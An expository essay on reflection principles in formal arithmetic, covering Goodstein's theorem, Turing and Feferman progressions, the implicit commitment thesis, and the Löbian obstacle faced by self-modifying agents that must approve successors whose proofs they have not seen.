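A designer who replaces these axioms with the rule "having proved □_T φ, assert φ" gains no new theorems if the theory is sound. Σ₁-soundness is enough, because □_T φ is a Σ₁ sentence. Repeated use of the rule also adds no theorems, because one can strip the boxes from □_T □_T φ one at a time.

The rule can still make some proofs much shorter, which is why Visser and Zoethout (2018), in *Provability Logic and the Completeness Principle*, call the resulting notion "fast provability". The rule is named after Rohit Parikh, who introduced it in 1971. Visser and Zoethout also show that their base theory, a weak arithmetic, cannot prove that the rule is safe, meaning that any contradiction obtainable with the rule is also obtainable without it. If the base theory could prove this, it would prove □_T □_T ⊥ → □_T ⊥. By Löb's theorem it would then prove □_T ⊥, and since the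 base theory is Σ₁-sound, T would be inconsistent.

Pona and Joosten (2019), in *The Reduction Property Revisited*, consider a version of the rule with a free variable, which allows a reasoner to infer ∀x φ(x) from ∀x □_T φ(ẋ). Adding this rule to T has the same effect as adding uniform reflection for T, because the premise is already a theorem when φ is one of the conditionals "if t is a proof of C, then C", so the reasoner can apply the rule immediately.

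The version for single sentences does not give this general trust. Even after using it a million times, a reasoner is not entitled to a statement about the next case.

### Goodstein sequences

A theorem about whole numbers shows how much depends on the step from proving each case to proving the general statement. We write a number as a sum of powers of 2, then write the exponents in the same way, until no number larger than 2 appears. We then replace every 2 by 3 and subtract 1. Next we write the result in the same way in base 3, replace every 3 by 4, subtract 1 again, and so on. For example, 4 is 2², which becomes 3³ = 27, and subtracting 1 leaves 26.

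| Base | Number | Written in that base | With ω in place of the base |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 2² | ω^ω |
| 3 | 26 | 3²·2 + 3·2 + 2 | ω²·2 + ω·2 + 2 |
| 4 | 41 | 4²·2 + 4·2 + 1 | ω²·2 + ω·2 + 1 |
| 5 | 60 | 5²·2 + 5·2 | ω²·2 + ω·2 |
| 6 | 83 | 6²·2 + 6 + 5 | ω²·2 + ω + 5 |

The Goodstein sequence starting from 3 is 3, 3, 3, 2, 1, 0, while the one starting from 4 climbs for an immensely long time. Yet Reuben Goodstein proved in 1944 that every such sequence reaches 0.

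Rathjen explains the proof in *Goodstein's theorem revisited* (2014). It uses the ordinals in the last column of the table, which continue the counting numbers past infinity. The ordinal ω comes after 0, 1, 2 and so on, followed by ω + 1 and later by ω·2, ω² and ω^ω. Changing the base doesn't change the ordinal, because ω stands for whatever the base is, but subtracting 1 makes the ordinal smaller. Ordinals cannot decrease forever, so the sequence must end. All the ordinals in this proof are below ε₀, the first ordinal larger than every tower in the sequence ω, ω^ω, ω^(ω^ω) and so on.

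Let G(m) be the statement that the sequence starting from m reaches 0. PA proves G(m) for each particular m, in principle by running the sequence to its end. But PA cannot use this fact to show that every G(m) has a proof, because it would first have to show that every run ends. *Slow Reflection* (2016) deals with the same difficulty for a related fast-growing function by using a construction due to the logician Gerhard Gentzen. The ordinal for m lies below a tower of ω's of some finite height. For each height, Gentzen's construction gives a PA proof of induction up to a tower that high. Taller towers need induction for more complex formulas, but PA can check that the construction always works. PA therefore proves

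∀m □_PA G(ṁ).

Laurence Kirby and Jeff Paris showed in 1982 that PA does not prove ∀m G(m). If we add uniform reflection for PA, the general statement follows in one step.

Here the rule for single sentences yields only G(0), G(1) and so on, which PA already proves. The obvious instance of the soundness schema does not help either, because its premise, that PA proves ∀m G(m), is false. The schema also cannot prove a broader version of the theorem, in which the base may grow according to any primitive recursive function (roughly, one computable with loops whose length is set in advance). *Some reflections on the relationship between logical incompleteness and concrete incompleteness* (2024) reports that, over PA, this version is equivalent to the 1-consistency of PA. Σ₁ reflection is another form of 1-consistency, which the schema cannot prove.

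Goodstein came close to the unprovability result himself. Rathjen recounts that the original manuscript claimed Goodstein's theorem was unprovable in number theory. The referee, Paul Bernays, objected that a statement about all sequences, with any schedule of bases, cannot be expressed in Gentzen's system. Goodstein removed the claim, though Rathjen argues that restricting the theorem to primitive recursive sequences would have saved it.

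### Reflection as induction

Uniform reflection looks like a principle about proofs, but it is equivalent to a principle about numbers. Take elementary arithmetic (EA), a fragment of PA that has induction only for formulas a computer can check by a bounded search. Suppose that φ holds of 0 and passes from each number to the next. For any particular n, pure logic leads from these assumptions to φ(n) in n steps. EA can prove that such a derivation exists for every n, and uniform reflection for EA then gives φ for all numbers. This is ordinary induction, so EA with uniform reflection for EA proves everything that PA proves. The converse also holds. Georg Kreisel and Azriel Lévy established this equivalence in the 1960s, along with its counterpart for PA, which Frittaion (2022), in *A note on fragments of uniform reflection in second order arithmetic*, writes as

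PA + RFN(PA) = PA + TI(ε₀).

RFN(PA) is uniform reflection for PA. TI(ε₀) is transfinite induction up to ε₀, the schema that if φ holds of an ordinal whenever it holds of all smaller ones, then φ holds of every ordinal below ε₀. (Arithmetic can state this because ordinals below ε₀ have finite expressions, which numbers can code.)

The Goodstein argument already proves one direction. PA proves that it can prove induction up to each finite tower of ω's, and reflection then gives induction up to all of them.

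For the other direction, suppose that PA proves φ(n). We can unfold the proof into an infinite tree in which every general statement is inferred from all its particular cases. Cut elimination then removes the intermediate lemmas. The resulting tree has a height below ε₀, and each formula in it is a part of φ(n) or an instance of such a part. The complexity of these formulas therefore has a fixed limit, so arithmetic can define truth for them. Induction along the height of the tree shows that every line is true, including φ(n).

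A reasoner that is unsure about uniform reflection for PA can therefore consider induction up to ε₀ instead, since both commit it to the same theorems. Gentzen used this induction in 1936 to prove PA consistent. His proof began the practice of measuring a theory by its proof-theoretic ordinal, roughly the point up to which the theory can prove orderings to be well-ordered, which is ε₀ for PA. Frittaion also describes how further reflection extends a theory's induction from an ordinal α to the next solution of ω^x = x beyond α. The next solution after ε₀ is ε₁, so each use of uniform reflection extends induction by a definite and very large amount.

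### Repeating the step

If T deserves trust, then so does T together with a reflection principle for T, and one can reflect on the new theory in turn. (Whether accepting a theory commits one to its soundness is a separate, philosophical question.) Call the enlarged theory T+1. When the principle is the soundness schema, T+1 is the theory T₁ from before. The sequence continues as follows:

- T+2 is T+1 with a reflection principle for T+1, and similarly for each finite number;
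- T+ω has all the axioms of T, T+1, T+2 and so on;
- T+ω+1 is T+ω with a reflection principle for T+ω.

Alan Turing studied such sequences, using consistency statements, in his doctoral thesis, published in 1939 as a study of "ordinal logics". He hoped to overcome incompleteness step by step, and in one sense he succeeded. For every true Π₁ sentence, including Goldbach's conjecture if it is true, some version of PA+ω+1 proves it.

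Writing a consistency statement for T+ω requires an arithmetical formula that defines its axioms, and this formula requires a notation for ω. In the standard system, a notation for ω is the code of a program that lists notations for 0, 1, 2 and so on. Many different programs produce this list, and the choice of program affects what T+ω+1 can prove.

De Coster sets out the construction behind Turing's theorem. For Goldbach's conjecture, let the program for a notation *a* list 0, 1, 2 and so on while checking even numbers. If it ever finds a counterexample, it lists *a*+1, the notation for the stage after *a* itself. (A program can refer to its own code by the method of the diagonal lemma.) Now reason in the theory at stage *a*+1, which has an axiom saying that the theory at stage *a* is consistent:

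1. Suppose the conjecture fails. The program then lists *a*+1.
2. The theory at stage *a* therefore contains the axioms of stage *a*+1, including the statement that the theory at stage *a* is consistent.
3. A theory that proves its own consistency is inconsistent, so the theory at stage *a* is inconsistent.
4. This contradicts the axiom, so the conjecture holds.

The proof is valid, and like the proofs from a self-trust axiom, it uses no facts about primes. If the conjecture is true, *a* is a notation for ω, and a sound T yields a sound theory at stage *a*+1. If the conjecture is false, *a* does not denote any ordinal, stage *a* includes its own consistency statement, and the theory is inconsistent. We can't tell which case holds without settling the conjecture, so the proof gives no new information about it. *On the hierarchy of natural theories* (Walsh 2021) quotes Turing's verdict that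 the theorem is "of no value", because choosing the notation assumes the truth of what one wants to prove.

Turing also conjectured that repeated use of the soundness schema would reach truths beyond Π₁. Feferman refuted this in 1962. Each instance of the schema follows from true Π₁ sentences, so together the stages prove nothing beyond what T plus the true Π₁ sentences prove, and some true Π₂ sentence remains unproved. Feferman then replaced the schema with uniform reflection and proved his completeness theorem, which states that, for a suitable notation, every true sentence of arithmetic is a theorem at some stage.

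Pakhomov, Rathjen and Rossegger (2024), in *Feferman's completeness theorem*, give Feferman's upper bound on how far reflection must be repeated as ω^(ω^(ω+1)), and prove sharper bounds for when it can be repeated along any computable well-ordering. A well-ordering of type ωⁿ + 1 is enough to prove any true Π₂ₙ₊₁ sentence, so ω + 1 is enough for any true Π₃ sentence. Such short orderings are enough because the choice of ordering encodes information about the sentence. In the simplest of their proofs, they turn a sentence φ into a computable ordering that is a well-ordering exactly when φ is true. Repeating uniform reflection along this ordering proves transfinite induction along it, from which φ follows. As with Turing's notation, recognising that the ordering is a well-ordering is as hard as recognising that φ is true.

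These results also complicate defining a theory's proof-theoretic ordinal as the least ordinal along which induction proves the theory consistent, because whether the proof works depends on how the ordinal is presented. Walsh reports that Kreisel could prove any reasonable theory consistent by induction along a sufficiently odd presentation of ω, while Lev Beklemishev could present any computable ordinal so badly that induction along it fails to prove consistency. The definition seems to work for notations that arise naturally, such as the usual expressions for ordinals below ε₀, but nobody has a precise definition of "natural".

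A designer can avoid most of this trouble by fixing an ordinary notation system in advance. Kreisel proposed a stricter safeguard, which Feferman later called an autonomous progression. The reasoner may move to a new stage only after its current theory has proved that the notation for that stage denotes an ordinal. The notation *a* above would fail this test until the reasoner could prove Goldbach's conjecture by some other means. With this restriction, the progression loses the completeness that Turing and Feferman obtained.

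### Unsound starting points and the missing last stage

Adding reflection preserves soundness but not consistency. Let U be PA plus the axiom "PA is inconsistent", the earlier example of a consistent theory with a false axiom. U proves its own inconsistency, □_U ⊥. If we add the soundness schema for U, the enlarged theory also has the instance □_U ⊥ → ⊥, so it proves ⊥.

That instance is true because U is consistent. The problem is U's false axiom, which leads to no contradiction until the reasoner begins to trust U, after which the reasoner can prove every statement.

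Weaker forms of trust can take longer to expose an error. Let V be PA plus the false axiom "PA proves that PA is inconsistent", or □_PA □_PA ⊥. Adding the consistency of V gives a theory that is still consistent, and only the next consistency statement produces a contradiction. The soundness schema for V exposes the error immediately, because it lets the reasoner move from "PA proves □_PA ⊥" to □_PA ⊥, and then to ⊥. If a theory is still consistent after one step of reflection, that is therefore poor evidence that the original theory was sound. The designer needs some other reason to believe in T, since the method transfers this belief without strengthening it.

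Even when T is sound, no stage proves its own reflection principle, and this includes T+ω. Any proof in T+ω uses finitely many axioms, so it is already a proof in T+n for some n, and T+ω includes a reflection principle for that T+n. For each of its theorems, T+ω can therefore prove that some earlier stage proves the theorem and that the theorem is true. But it cannot prove that for every n, everything T+n proves is true. Even proving this for the single sentence ⊥ would amount to proving its own consistency. Similarly, PA proves that each particular Goodstein sequence terminates, but not that all of them do. Adding uniform reflection for T+ω supplies the missing general statement and gives T+ω+1, which cannot prove the corresponding statement about its own proofs.

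## Whether accepting a theory justifies accepting its soundness

A consistent T cannot prove its own reflection principles, so no proof in T can justify adding one. A stronger theory can prove them, but then the reasoner needs a reason to trust the stronger theory. But many logicians have thought that someone who accepts T needs no new reasons to accept its reflection principles. Gödel remarked in 1946 that contemplating a formal system yields new axioms "exactly as evident and justified" as the old ones. Feferman later wrote that whoever accepts a theory ought to accept what is implicit in it "on the same fundamental grounds", and he counted reflection principles as part of this. The philosopher Walter Dean, who disputes this view, named it the implicit commitment thesis in 2015.

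In *Reflection in the Mathematical Sciences*, Horsten collects these remarks and finds two claims in Feferman's version. One is that accepting T while refusing its reflection principles would be irrational. The other is that accepting those principles requires no reasons beyond those for accepting T. Someone can hold either claim without the other.

### The case for commitment

It would be odd to assert every axiom of PA, be willing to assert whatever follows from them, and have no opinion on whether a contradiction follows. The philosopher Neil Tennant suggested that the soundness schema merely expresses this willingness to assert theorems. Jeffrey Ketland objected that being true differs from being accepted. Horsten points out that the reflection rule, which permits asserting φ after proving □φ, expresses the willingness better, and it adds no theorems to a sound theory.

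A more substantial argument uses truth. The axioms of T are true and the rules preserve truth, so by induction on the length of proofs, every theorem of T is true. This is a good argument, but it uses a truth predicate inside an induction. For PA, that means adopting the stronger theory CT, which raises the question of why the reasoner should accept CT.

Brauer (2022), in *In Defense of the Implicit Commitment Thesis*, looks for an argument that does without truth. It concerns mathematical certainty, which Brauer defines as the absence of mathematical grounds for doubt, and runs as follows for any sentence φ:

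1. It is certain that if the axioms of T hold and T proves φ, then φ holds.
2. If an implication and its first half are both certain, so is its second half.
3. The axioms of T are certain.
4. Therefore, it is certain that if T proves φ, then φ holds.

Brauer's example of a theory that is certain is Robinson arithmetic, a short list of axioms about 0, 1, addition, multiplication and order. Anyone who doubts that the argument ever applies has to give a mathematical reason for doubting these axioms.

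The argument depends mainly on line 1. Suppose that T has finitely many axioms. T proves all of them, so if it also proved line 1 for every φ, it would prove its own soundness schema, and by Löb's theorem it would be inconsistent. Confidence that deduction never leads from axioms that hold to a sentence that fails therefore needs grounds beyond the axioms of T. Few people would reject this assumption, but it can have large consequences. In *The Implicit Commitment of Arithmetical Theories and Its Semantic Core*, Nicolai and Piazza (2018) add uniform reflection for pure logic, which has no mathematical axioms, to an arithmetic too weak to prove that 2ⁿ exists for every n. The resulting theory contains all of PA.

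Brauer claims only the soundness schema and stays neutral on uniform and global reflection. The argument also does not extend to theories that are well supported but uncertain, because ordinary justification does not pass automatically from axioms to everything provable from them. If it did, nobody could have a justified belief in an inconsistent theory, since 0 = 1 would then be justified too. But Gottlob Frege had respectable reasons for his axioms until Bertrand Russell derived a contradiction from them in 1902.

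### Dean's objection

Dean argued that some theories are epistemically stable, and gave two examples. A theory is epistemically stable if there is a coherent reason to accept it that does not oblige anyone to accept a statement the theory cannot prove.

The first is finitism, David Hilbert's restriction of mathematics to reasoning about finite objects without treating the numbers as a completed whole. William Tait argued that finitist reasoning coincides with primitive recursive arithmetic (PRA), which has induction only for formulas without "every" or "some". If accepting a theory committed someone to uniform reflection for it, a finitist would have to accept uniform reflection for EA, which is no stronger than PRA. EA with uniform reflection proves all the induction axioms of PA, including many that the finitist rejects.

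The second example is Daniel Isaacson's view that PA captures exactly the arithmetical truths that we can see from our grasp of the natural numbers alone. Isaacson agrees that PA is consistent and that Goodstein's theorem is true, but he thinks that seeing either requires hidden higher-order concepts, such as the concept of a set of numbers. So he can accept the reflection principles for PA, but not on the same grounds as PA.

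Horsten and Brauer both think finitism is a special case. PRA cannot express "there is a proof of φ", because it has no quantifiers. The finitist can see that each principle of PRA is correct but cannot survey them all, because doing so would take a general concept of function, which finitism lacks. Brauer concludes that the finitist never accepts PRA under a description of its axioms, so the thesis does not apply. This reply would be less convincing for a program, which can have a complete description of PRA in its own proof checker. In response to Isaacson's view, Brauer concedes that the fully general thesis fails and defends a weaker one.

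Dean also pointed out that uniform reflection for PA is equivalent to transfinite induction up to ε₀. Accepting PA seems a poor reason for believing in such induction. Horsten replies that one of two equivalent principles can be easier to justify than the other. This is true, but someone who finds reflection obvious and induction up to ε₀ doubtful has to revise one of the two judgements.

### What the replies would let a reasoner add

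Nicolai and Piazza accept Dean's examples and divide the commitment into two parts. Everyone who accepts T takes on a fixed core of axioms describing how the truth of a sentence depends on the truth of its parts, plus the statement that all the non-logical axioms of T are true. The other part depends on a person's reasons for accepting T. It is empty for Isaacson, but for Feferman it includes much of the theory of real numbers.

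With the core, a reasoner can prove that modus ponens preserves truth. It cannot prove that every theorem of T is true, because that proof would be an induction on the length of proofs, and the core does not allow induction on formulas containing the truth predicate. Graham Leigh proved that for any T containing EA, the core adds no theorems in T's own language. This makes the core safe for the finitist to accept, but it also means that a reasoner gains no instance of the soundness schema that T lacked. Nicolai and Piazza defend the thesis by limiting the guaranteed part of the commitment to something too weak for self-trust.

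Łełyk and Nicolai (2023), in *Implicit Commitment in a General Setting*, obtain much more from two axioms about commitment itself, which they first proposed in 2022:

- **Invariance.** Suppose a weak arithmetic proves that some fast procedure turns every proof in T′ into a proof of the same sentence in T. Then accepting T brings every commitment that accepting T′ brings.
- **Reflection.** Suppose the weak arithmetic proves that φ(0), φ(1), φ(2) and so on are all axioms of T. Then accepting T brings a commitment to "φ(x) for every x".

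T proves every sentence of the form "if t is a proof of φ(x), then φ(x)", for particular t and x. Let T′ be T with all these theorems added as axioms. By Reflection, anyone who accepts T′ is committed to the general statement for all t and x, which is uniform reflection for T. By Invariance, anyone who accepts T has the same commitment.

Neither axiom alone yields uniform reflection for T. Invariance would hold even if accepting T committed one only to T, and Reflection by itself adds nothing to a theory like PA. Together they require no more than T plus uniform reflection for T, which satisfies both. A reasoner that starts from PA and has both axioms built in can prove Goodstein's theorem.

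Horsten complains that Łełyk and Nicolai never explain what justifies Reflection. Reflection is plausible for a schema such as induction, since people who accept the schema understand from the start that it covers every case. But the proof applies Reflection to theorems that T proves one at a time and that become axioms only by relabelling, and Isaacson's followers can reasonably refuse that step. The derivation also relies on every number having a numeral. When Łełyk and Nicolai added a name for every set to set theory, Reflection became trivial, because the new names do not appear in the set-theoretic axioms and so a proof of φ for one new name already works for all sets.

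Horsten (2021) argues in *On Reflection* that reflecting on a theory one accepts can lead to a warranted belief in its consistency, even without an argument for that consistency. The warrant is an entitlement, a notion from the philosophers Tyler Burge and Crispin Wright, and doesn't require a justification. For example, someone looking through a microscope may rely on her eyesight without testing it first, as long as she has no reason to doubt it and any test would depend on something no more secure than her eyesight.

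In the book, Horsten describes how this works for a reasoner that believes PA and has never considered whether it is consistent. The reasoner notices that it is disposed to believe whatever PA proves. It then asks what would happen if PA proved a contradiction, and sees that its mathematical work would collapse. It can rationally respond either by lowering its confidence in PA or by coming to believe that PA is consistent. If it does the second, it can use Gödel's coding to express the belief as a sentence of arithmetic.

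This permits the reasoner to reflect but does not oblige it to, so Horsten replaces Feferman's "ought to accept" with "can rationally come to believe". The permission most clearly covers consistency. For the soundness schema, the reasoner has to ask whether PA might prove φ although φ is false, which requires at least a rudimentary concept of truth. Horsten thinks the process still works for the schema but is more tentative about uniform reflection.

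Halbach (2026), in *Incompleteness, Reflection, and Implicit Commitment*, says that he would not accept this reasoning in a logic exam in place of a soundness proof. He notes that people have made bad mistakes even in formulating the rules of logic. An inductive soundness proof requires checking each rule, which would reveal such a mistake, whereas Horsten's reasoner can go through every step without looking at the rules.

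Martin Fischer, Horsten and Carlo Nicolai applied entitlement to theories of truth in 2021. According to Brocci and Leigh's *Minimising disquotational truth* (2026), the three also required a trustworthy theory to be consistent with its own reflection principles. Their theory of truth, which uses a non-classical logic, meets this condition. They then let the reasoner repeat reflection up to Γ₀, an ordinal far beyond ε₀. Brocci and Leigh object that repeating reflection this far over PA would yield essentially the same theorems about numbers, so the theory of truth contributes little to them.

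### Repeating the argument, and Weaver's challenge

If accepting T commits a reasoner to T+1, then accepting T+1 should commit it to T+2, and so on. In Brauer's account, certainty passes from each stage to the next in this way. Łełyk and Nicolai at first treated commitment as a single step, but in 2023 they iterated it and showed that it reaches every stage below ω², the limit of ω, ω·2, ω·3, … They conjecture that it goes at least as far as ω^ω.

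The argument does not single out a last stage. Feferman's limit comes from his requirement that the reasoner first prove that the notation for the next stage denotes an ordinal. He used this requirement to analyse predicativism, a view that accepts the natural numbers but accepts a set of numbers only if we can define it without referring to the totality of sets of numbers. By his analysis, the predicativist can justify the theory at each level below Γ₀, but cannot see that all of these levels are justified, because that requires induction up to Γ₀, which the predicativist lacks.

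The mathematician Nik Weaver challenged this analysis in 2005. The analysis seems to require someone who sees that he would accept each statement in a certain set yet cannot accept them all, and it is hard to understand what would stop him. A defender of Feferman could reply that only an outsider sees that the predicativist would accept each statement, while the predicativist himself accepts each level as he comes to it. But then we need to know why an intelligent predicativist could not follow the outsider's reasoning.

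If "accept" means "prove", a formal reasoner can accept every instance of a general statement without accepting the statement itself. For example, a consistent theory T, such as Peano arithmetic, proves that for every text t, T can prove "t is not a proof of 0 = 1 in T". But T cannot prove the general statement that no text is a proof of 0 = 1 in T, because that statement asserts T's own consistency.

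T+1 can prove this statement about T, but not the corresponding one about itself. Every consistent reasoner of this kind is therefore an actor like Weaver's. The example doesn't settle whether a rational person could be one, since a person's acceptance may not correspond to any fixed theory. (In 2013 Weaver proposed formal systems meant to verify their own soundness.)

For the same reason, repeating the argument for commitment never yields a self-trust axiom. Each new theory, like T₁, has soundness axioms only for earlier theories.

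A reasoner might try to skip the stages by accepting all its commitments at once. Suppose these commitments were the theorems of some theory C, and the reasoner recognised and accepted C. The thesis would then commit the reasoner to the soundness of C, so C would contain its own soundness schema and be inconsistent. Brauer similarly derives that nobody can be mathematically certain that a computable list of axioms captures exactly the mathematically certain statements.

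### Sound and unsound reasoners

If the implicit commitment thesis applied to every theory, anyone who accepted U, which is PA plus the axiom "PA is inconsistent", would be committed to every sentence. Dean's statement of the thesis avoids this by covering only theories that satisfy a strong form of consistency. Halbach objects that a reasoner can make the commitment explicit only if it can tell whether the thesis applies to its theory. A reasoner generally cannot tell whether its theory is consistent in this sense, let alone sound.

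Horsten faces the same difficulty with the example of a man who bases his beliefs on a guru's teachings simply because he assumes that the guru is holy. The man can notice that he relies on the guru and come to believe that the guru is reliable, much as the mathematician comes to believe that PA is consistent. Horsten holds that only the mathematician is entitled to the new belief, because only she had a justification for her initial beliefs. But he does not require her to know that she had one, so the difference between the two lies in the origin of their beliefs, which neither has to examine.

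Reflection can fail even for a natural theory with no obviously bad axiom. Halbach describes one that adds to PA a truth predicate that also applies to sentences containing the word "true". By its axioms, the negation of a sentence is true exactly when the sentence is not, and similar axioms cover "and" and "every". The theory proves nothing about numbers that PA doesn't already prove, and it is the obvious theory for proving that logical deduction preserves truth.

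We can add global reflection for this theory, then for the result, and so on. At every finite stage, all the theorems about numbers are true. But the finite stages together prove that 0, 1, 2 and so on each have a certain property, and also that some number lacks it. A reasoner could therefore reflect any finite number of times without contradiction, but reflecting once more on all these stages together would make it inconsistent. Halbach calls this the overthinking objection, because the thesis would rule out accepting a theory that looks reasonable.

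The problem remains even when no truth predicate applies to sentences that contain it. Halbach's next example is a theory with an infinite series of truth predicates, each of which applies only to sentences built with later ones. All its theorems about numbers are true, but adding its own uniform reflection principle once makes it inconsistent.

A well-known theory of truth due to Feferman, KF, fails for another reason. It treats the liar sentence, "this sentence is not true", as an exception to the usual laws of truth. But KF itself uses classical logic, so it proves "either the liar sentence or its negation". By global reflection this theorem is true, so by KF's axioms one of its two halves is true. If either half is true, so is the other, and some versions of KF rule this out. The condition proposed by Fischer, Horsten and Nicolai therefore excludes KF. Some theories of truth do meet the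 condition, such as the one Brocci and Leigh start from, which asserts "φ is true if and only if φ" only when every occurrence of "true" in φ lies under an even number of negations.

Passing does not show that a theory is sound, because some theories with false axioms remain consistent when their uniform reflection principles are added, just as V remains consistent when its consistency statement is added. Let W be PA plus the false axiom "PA with uniform reflection for PA is inconsistent". If W proves φ, then PA proves that the false axiom implies φ. Uniform reflection for PA then gives us the implication itself, and φ follows because W contains the axiom. Adding W's uniform reflection principle to W therefore gives the same theory as adding PA's. This theory is consistent, because PA with uniform reflection for PA could refute the false axiom only by proving its own consistency.

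A reasoner that starts from W can thus go through Horsten's process, or apply the axioms of Łełyk and Nicolai, and adopt uniform reflection for W without reaching a contradiction. It takes the same steps as a reasoner that starts from PA but ends up trusting a theory with a false axiom. A second round of reflection would expose the error, but for any finite number of rounds there is a similar false axiom that none of them would expose.

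Halbach suspects that implicit commitment is a delusion. People readily assume that some structure satisfies their axioms, or adopt a theory of truth, then prove soundness informally and forget what they added. This does little harm with PA, where the additions are familiar, but with less familiar theories it may be unclear what to add or whether the additions are consistent. A designer who gives a reasoner a reflection principle for T should therefore write down what supports it, such as a theory of truth or, for PA, induction up to ε₀, and not count the reasoner's acceptance of T as support.

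## Approving a successor whose proofs have not been seen

An agent needs a reflection principle when it has to rely on conclusions that another agent has not yet reached. *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle* (Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff, 2013) models this situation with a parent agent that can build a successor and leave the remaining work to it. A design "tiles" if agents with that design approve successors with the same design.

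The model leaves out most of the difficulties of real decisions. The environment is deterministic, and the parent has a full description of it. The parent performs an act only if it has proved in T that the act leads either to its goal or to a harmless default, in which nothing important changes. The successor follows the same rule.

Consider an agent that can write two numbers into a register. It gains $20 if they have sum 8 and product 12, gets $0 if it writes nothing, and loses $1000 if it writes any other pair. The answer is 2 and 6, and the agent could write these numbers itself, but suppose it would rather build a successor that is better at algebra and let the successor write them.

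### The step that needs soundness

Call an outcome acceptable if it is the goal or the default. Before building the successor S, the parent has to prove that doing so leads to an acceptable outcome. The obvious argument has four steps:

1. S performs an act b only if T proves "if S performs b, the outcome is acceptable". The parent can establish this by reading S's code.
2. If T proves that sentence, the sentence is true.
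3. So if S performs b, the outcome is acceptable.
4. This holds for every act b, and if S does nothing, the outcome is the default. Building S therefore leads to an acceptable outcome.

Only step 2 needs a soundness schema for the successor's axioms. The parent takes this step for all acts at once, so it needs uniform reflection unless it can list the acts. A parent that reasons in T+1 has step 2 as an axiom. But by Löb's theorem, a parent that reasons in T can prove step 2 for an act b only if it can already prove "if S performs b, the outcome is acceptable".

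The problem arises even in an example as simple as the register. Step 2 is easy for 2 and 6, because the parent can check that pair by calculation. It is hard for pairs that S will never write. To show that S won't write 3 and 3, the parent has to show that T does not prove 3 + 3 = 8. An inconsistent theory would prove this equation, so the parent would be proving its own theory consistent, which Gödel's second incompleteness theorem rules out. The parent therefore cannot exclude a loss of $1000, although anyone who accepts that T is consistent can see that the loss won't happen.

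This is the Löbian obstacle. Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, describe how one would like the parent to reason: the successor reasons much as I do, my reasoning is sound, so the successor's reasoning is sound too. The parent cannot prove the second premise.

### Why the parent must not foresee the successor's acts

The parent could avoid step 2 by running S's program in advance and seeing it write 2 and 6. T can verify any finished computation, so the parent could prove that S writes this pair and no other. It has already checked the pair, so it does not need to believe that T is sound.

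Yudkowsky and Herreshoff exclude this solution with a requirement they call the Vingean principle, after the writer Vernor Vinge, who stressed how hard it is to predict agents smarter than oneself. The parent must approve the successor because of how it chooses its acts, without working out which acts it will choose. The formal argument may therefore refer to the successor's acts only in general statements about every act b. The reason, according to Soares and Fallenstein, is that if the parent could check what the successor would do in every scenario, the successor would be no smarter than the parent. They contrast a military drone, which engineers might verify against fixed rules of engagement, with an artificial general that has to run a whole war and whose decisions nobody could list beforehand.

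Without the principle, results about trust are easy to prove. Demski and colleagues prove one for an agent that chooses its entire policy, covering every situation it might meet, in a single calculation. Under a fairness assumption, such an agent never strictly prefers a policy that involves modifying itself. They find the result unsatisfying because the agent does no significant reasoning about other versions of itself, and because no powerful agent could feasibly choose all its actions at once. In *Vingean Reflection*, Fallenstein and Soares study the harder problem, in which an agent must judge later versions of itself that may be far more intelligent than it is.

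### A supply of trust that runs out

If the parent cannot look ahead, it can still approve a successor with weaker axioms. A parent with T+n has the soundness axioms for T+(n−1), so it can build a successor that uses T+(n−1). That successor can build one that uses T+(n−2). After n modifications, the agent has only T, and any further successor would have to be weaker than T.

Starting from T+ω doesn't help, because the first successor must use T+n for some particular n, and only finitely many successors can follow it. Larger ordinals fail too, because ordinals cannot decrease forever.

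The agent also loses theorems with each modification. If the principle is uniform reflection, an agent that uses PA+1 can prove that every Goodstein sequence reaches 0, but its successor, which uses PA, cannot. The parent would have to accept this loss even if it only wanted to speed up a subroutine. Yudkowsky objected to this in particular, arguing that most self-modifications should leave most of the agent alone and that a small one should not force it to change the mathematics it believes.

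A designer could choose an enormous n, such as 10¹⁰⁰. If T is sound, so is T+10¹⁰⁰, and no agent will modify itself that many times. I think this answer is better than its reputation if all we want is a long series of modifications, but it doesn't help two agents that have the same axioms, because neither can prove that the other's conclusions are true, however large n is.

### Four requirements for a solution

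Yudkowsky and Herreshoff accordingly ask for more than a long series of successors. They set four requirements:

- The agent can approve successors without limit, and none of them falls below a fixed strength (indefinite trust).
- If the agent believes that it can prove φ(n) for every number n, it believes "φ(n) for every n" (coherent quantified belief).
- If the agent knows that it can prove φ, it can rely on φ before producing the proof (reflective trust).
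- The agent can rely on a reasoner that it finds in its environment and knows to use its own axioms (naturalistic trust).

In *Naturalistic trust among AIs*, an AI that reasons in PA finds an automated theorem prover and carefully establishes that the prover also uses PA. The prover displays a lemma that the AI would find very useful. The AI can conclude that PA proves the lemma, but not that the lemma is true.

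*Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (Weaver, 2013) gives a case where reflective trust matters. An agent may have a short proof that an algorithm will produce a formal proof of φ, even though the formal proof would be astronomically long. The agent knows how the calculation would end, but it isn't allowed to act on φ until it has carried out the calculation.

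Ordinary theories cannot meet all four requirements as they stand. Weaver notes that no consistent theory containing PA has coherent quantified belief, because such a theory can prove that, for every number n, it proves "n does not code a proof of 0 = 1", but it cannot prove that no number codes such a proof. Löb's theorem also rules out reflective or naturalistic trust if that trust means believing □φ → φ for one's own theory.

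An agent might still act on □φ without believing φ. Weaver points out that we can program it to treat a proof of □A as permission for whatever a proof of A would permit. If a helper reports a proof that 2 and 6 are correct, and the agent verifies that the helper uses T, the agent may write those numbers. This rule is safe if T is sound. It handles the display and the astronomically long proof, but not general statements, because "for each n, T proves A(n)" is weaker than "T proves that A(n) holds for every n".

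### Two failed repairs

The same idea suggests a way to approve successors. Suppose the successor proves that its act is good, meaning that the act leads to an acceptable outcome. The parent then knows that the act is provably good, and the parent's own parent knows that it is provably provably good. Each generation adds a box. So perhaps the agent should act whenever it proves

"for some number k, □□…□Good(b), with k boxes".

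This criterion fails because of the words "for some number k". When the successor acts, the parent learns that T proves that some such k exists. To meet its own criterion, the parent needs to know that there is a particular k for which T proves the version with k boxes. A theory can prove that a number with some property exists without proving that any particular number has it. For example, PA plus "PA is inconsistent" proves that some number codes a proof of a contradiction in PA, but doesn't prove this of any particular number. The parent cannot rule out that T does the same with k.

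Weaver describes a smaller case, which he credits to Cameron Freer. Suppose the agent proves "A, or A is provable". Either way, the act that A permits ought to be allowed. But the agent cannot in general use this to derive A, □A, or A with any larger number of boxes.

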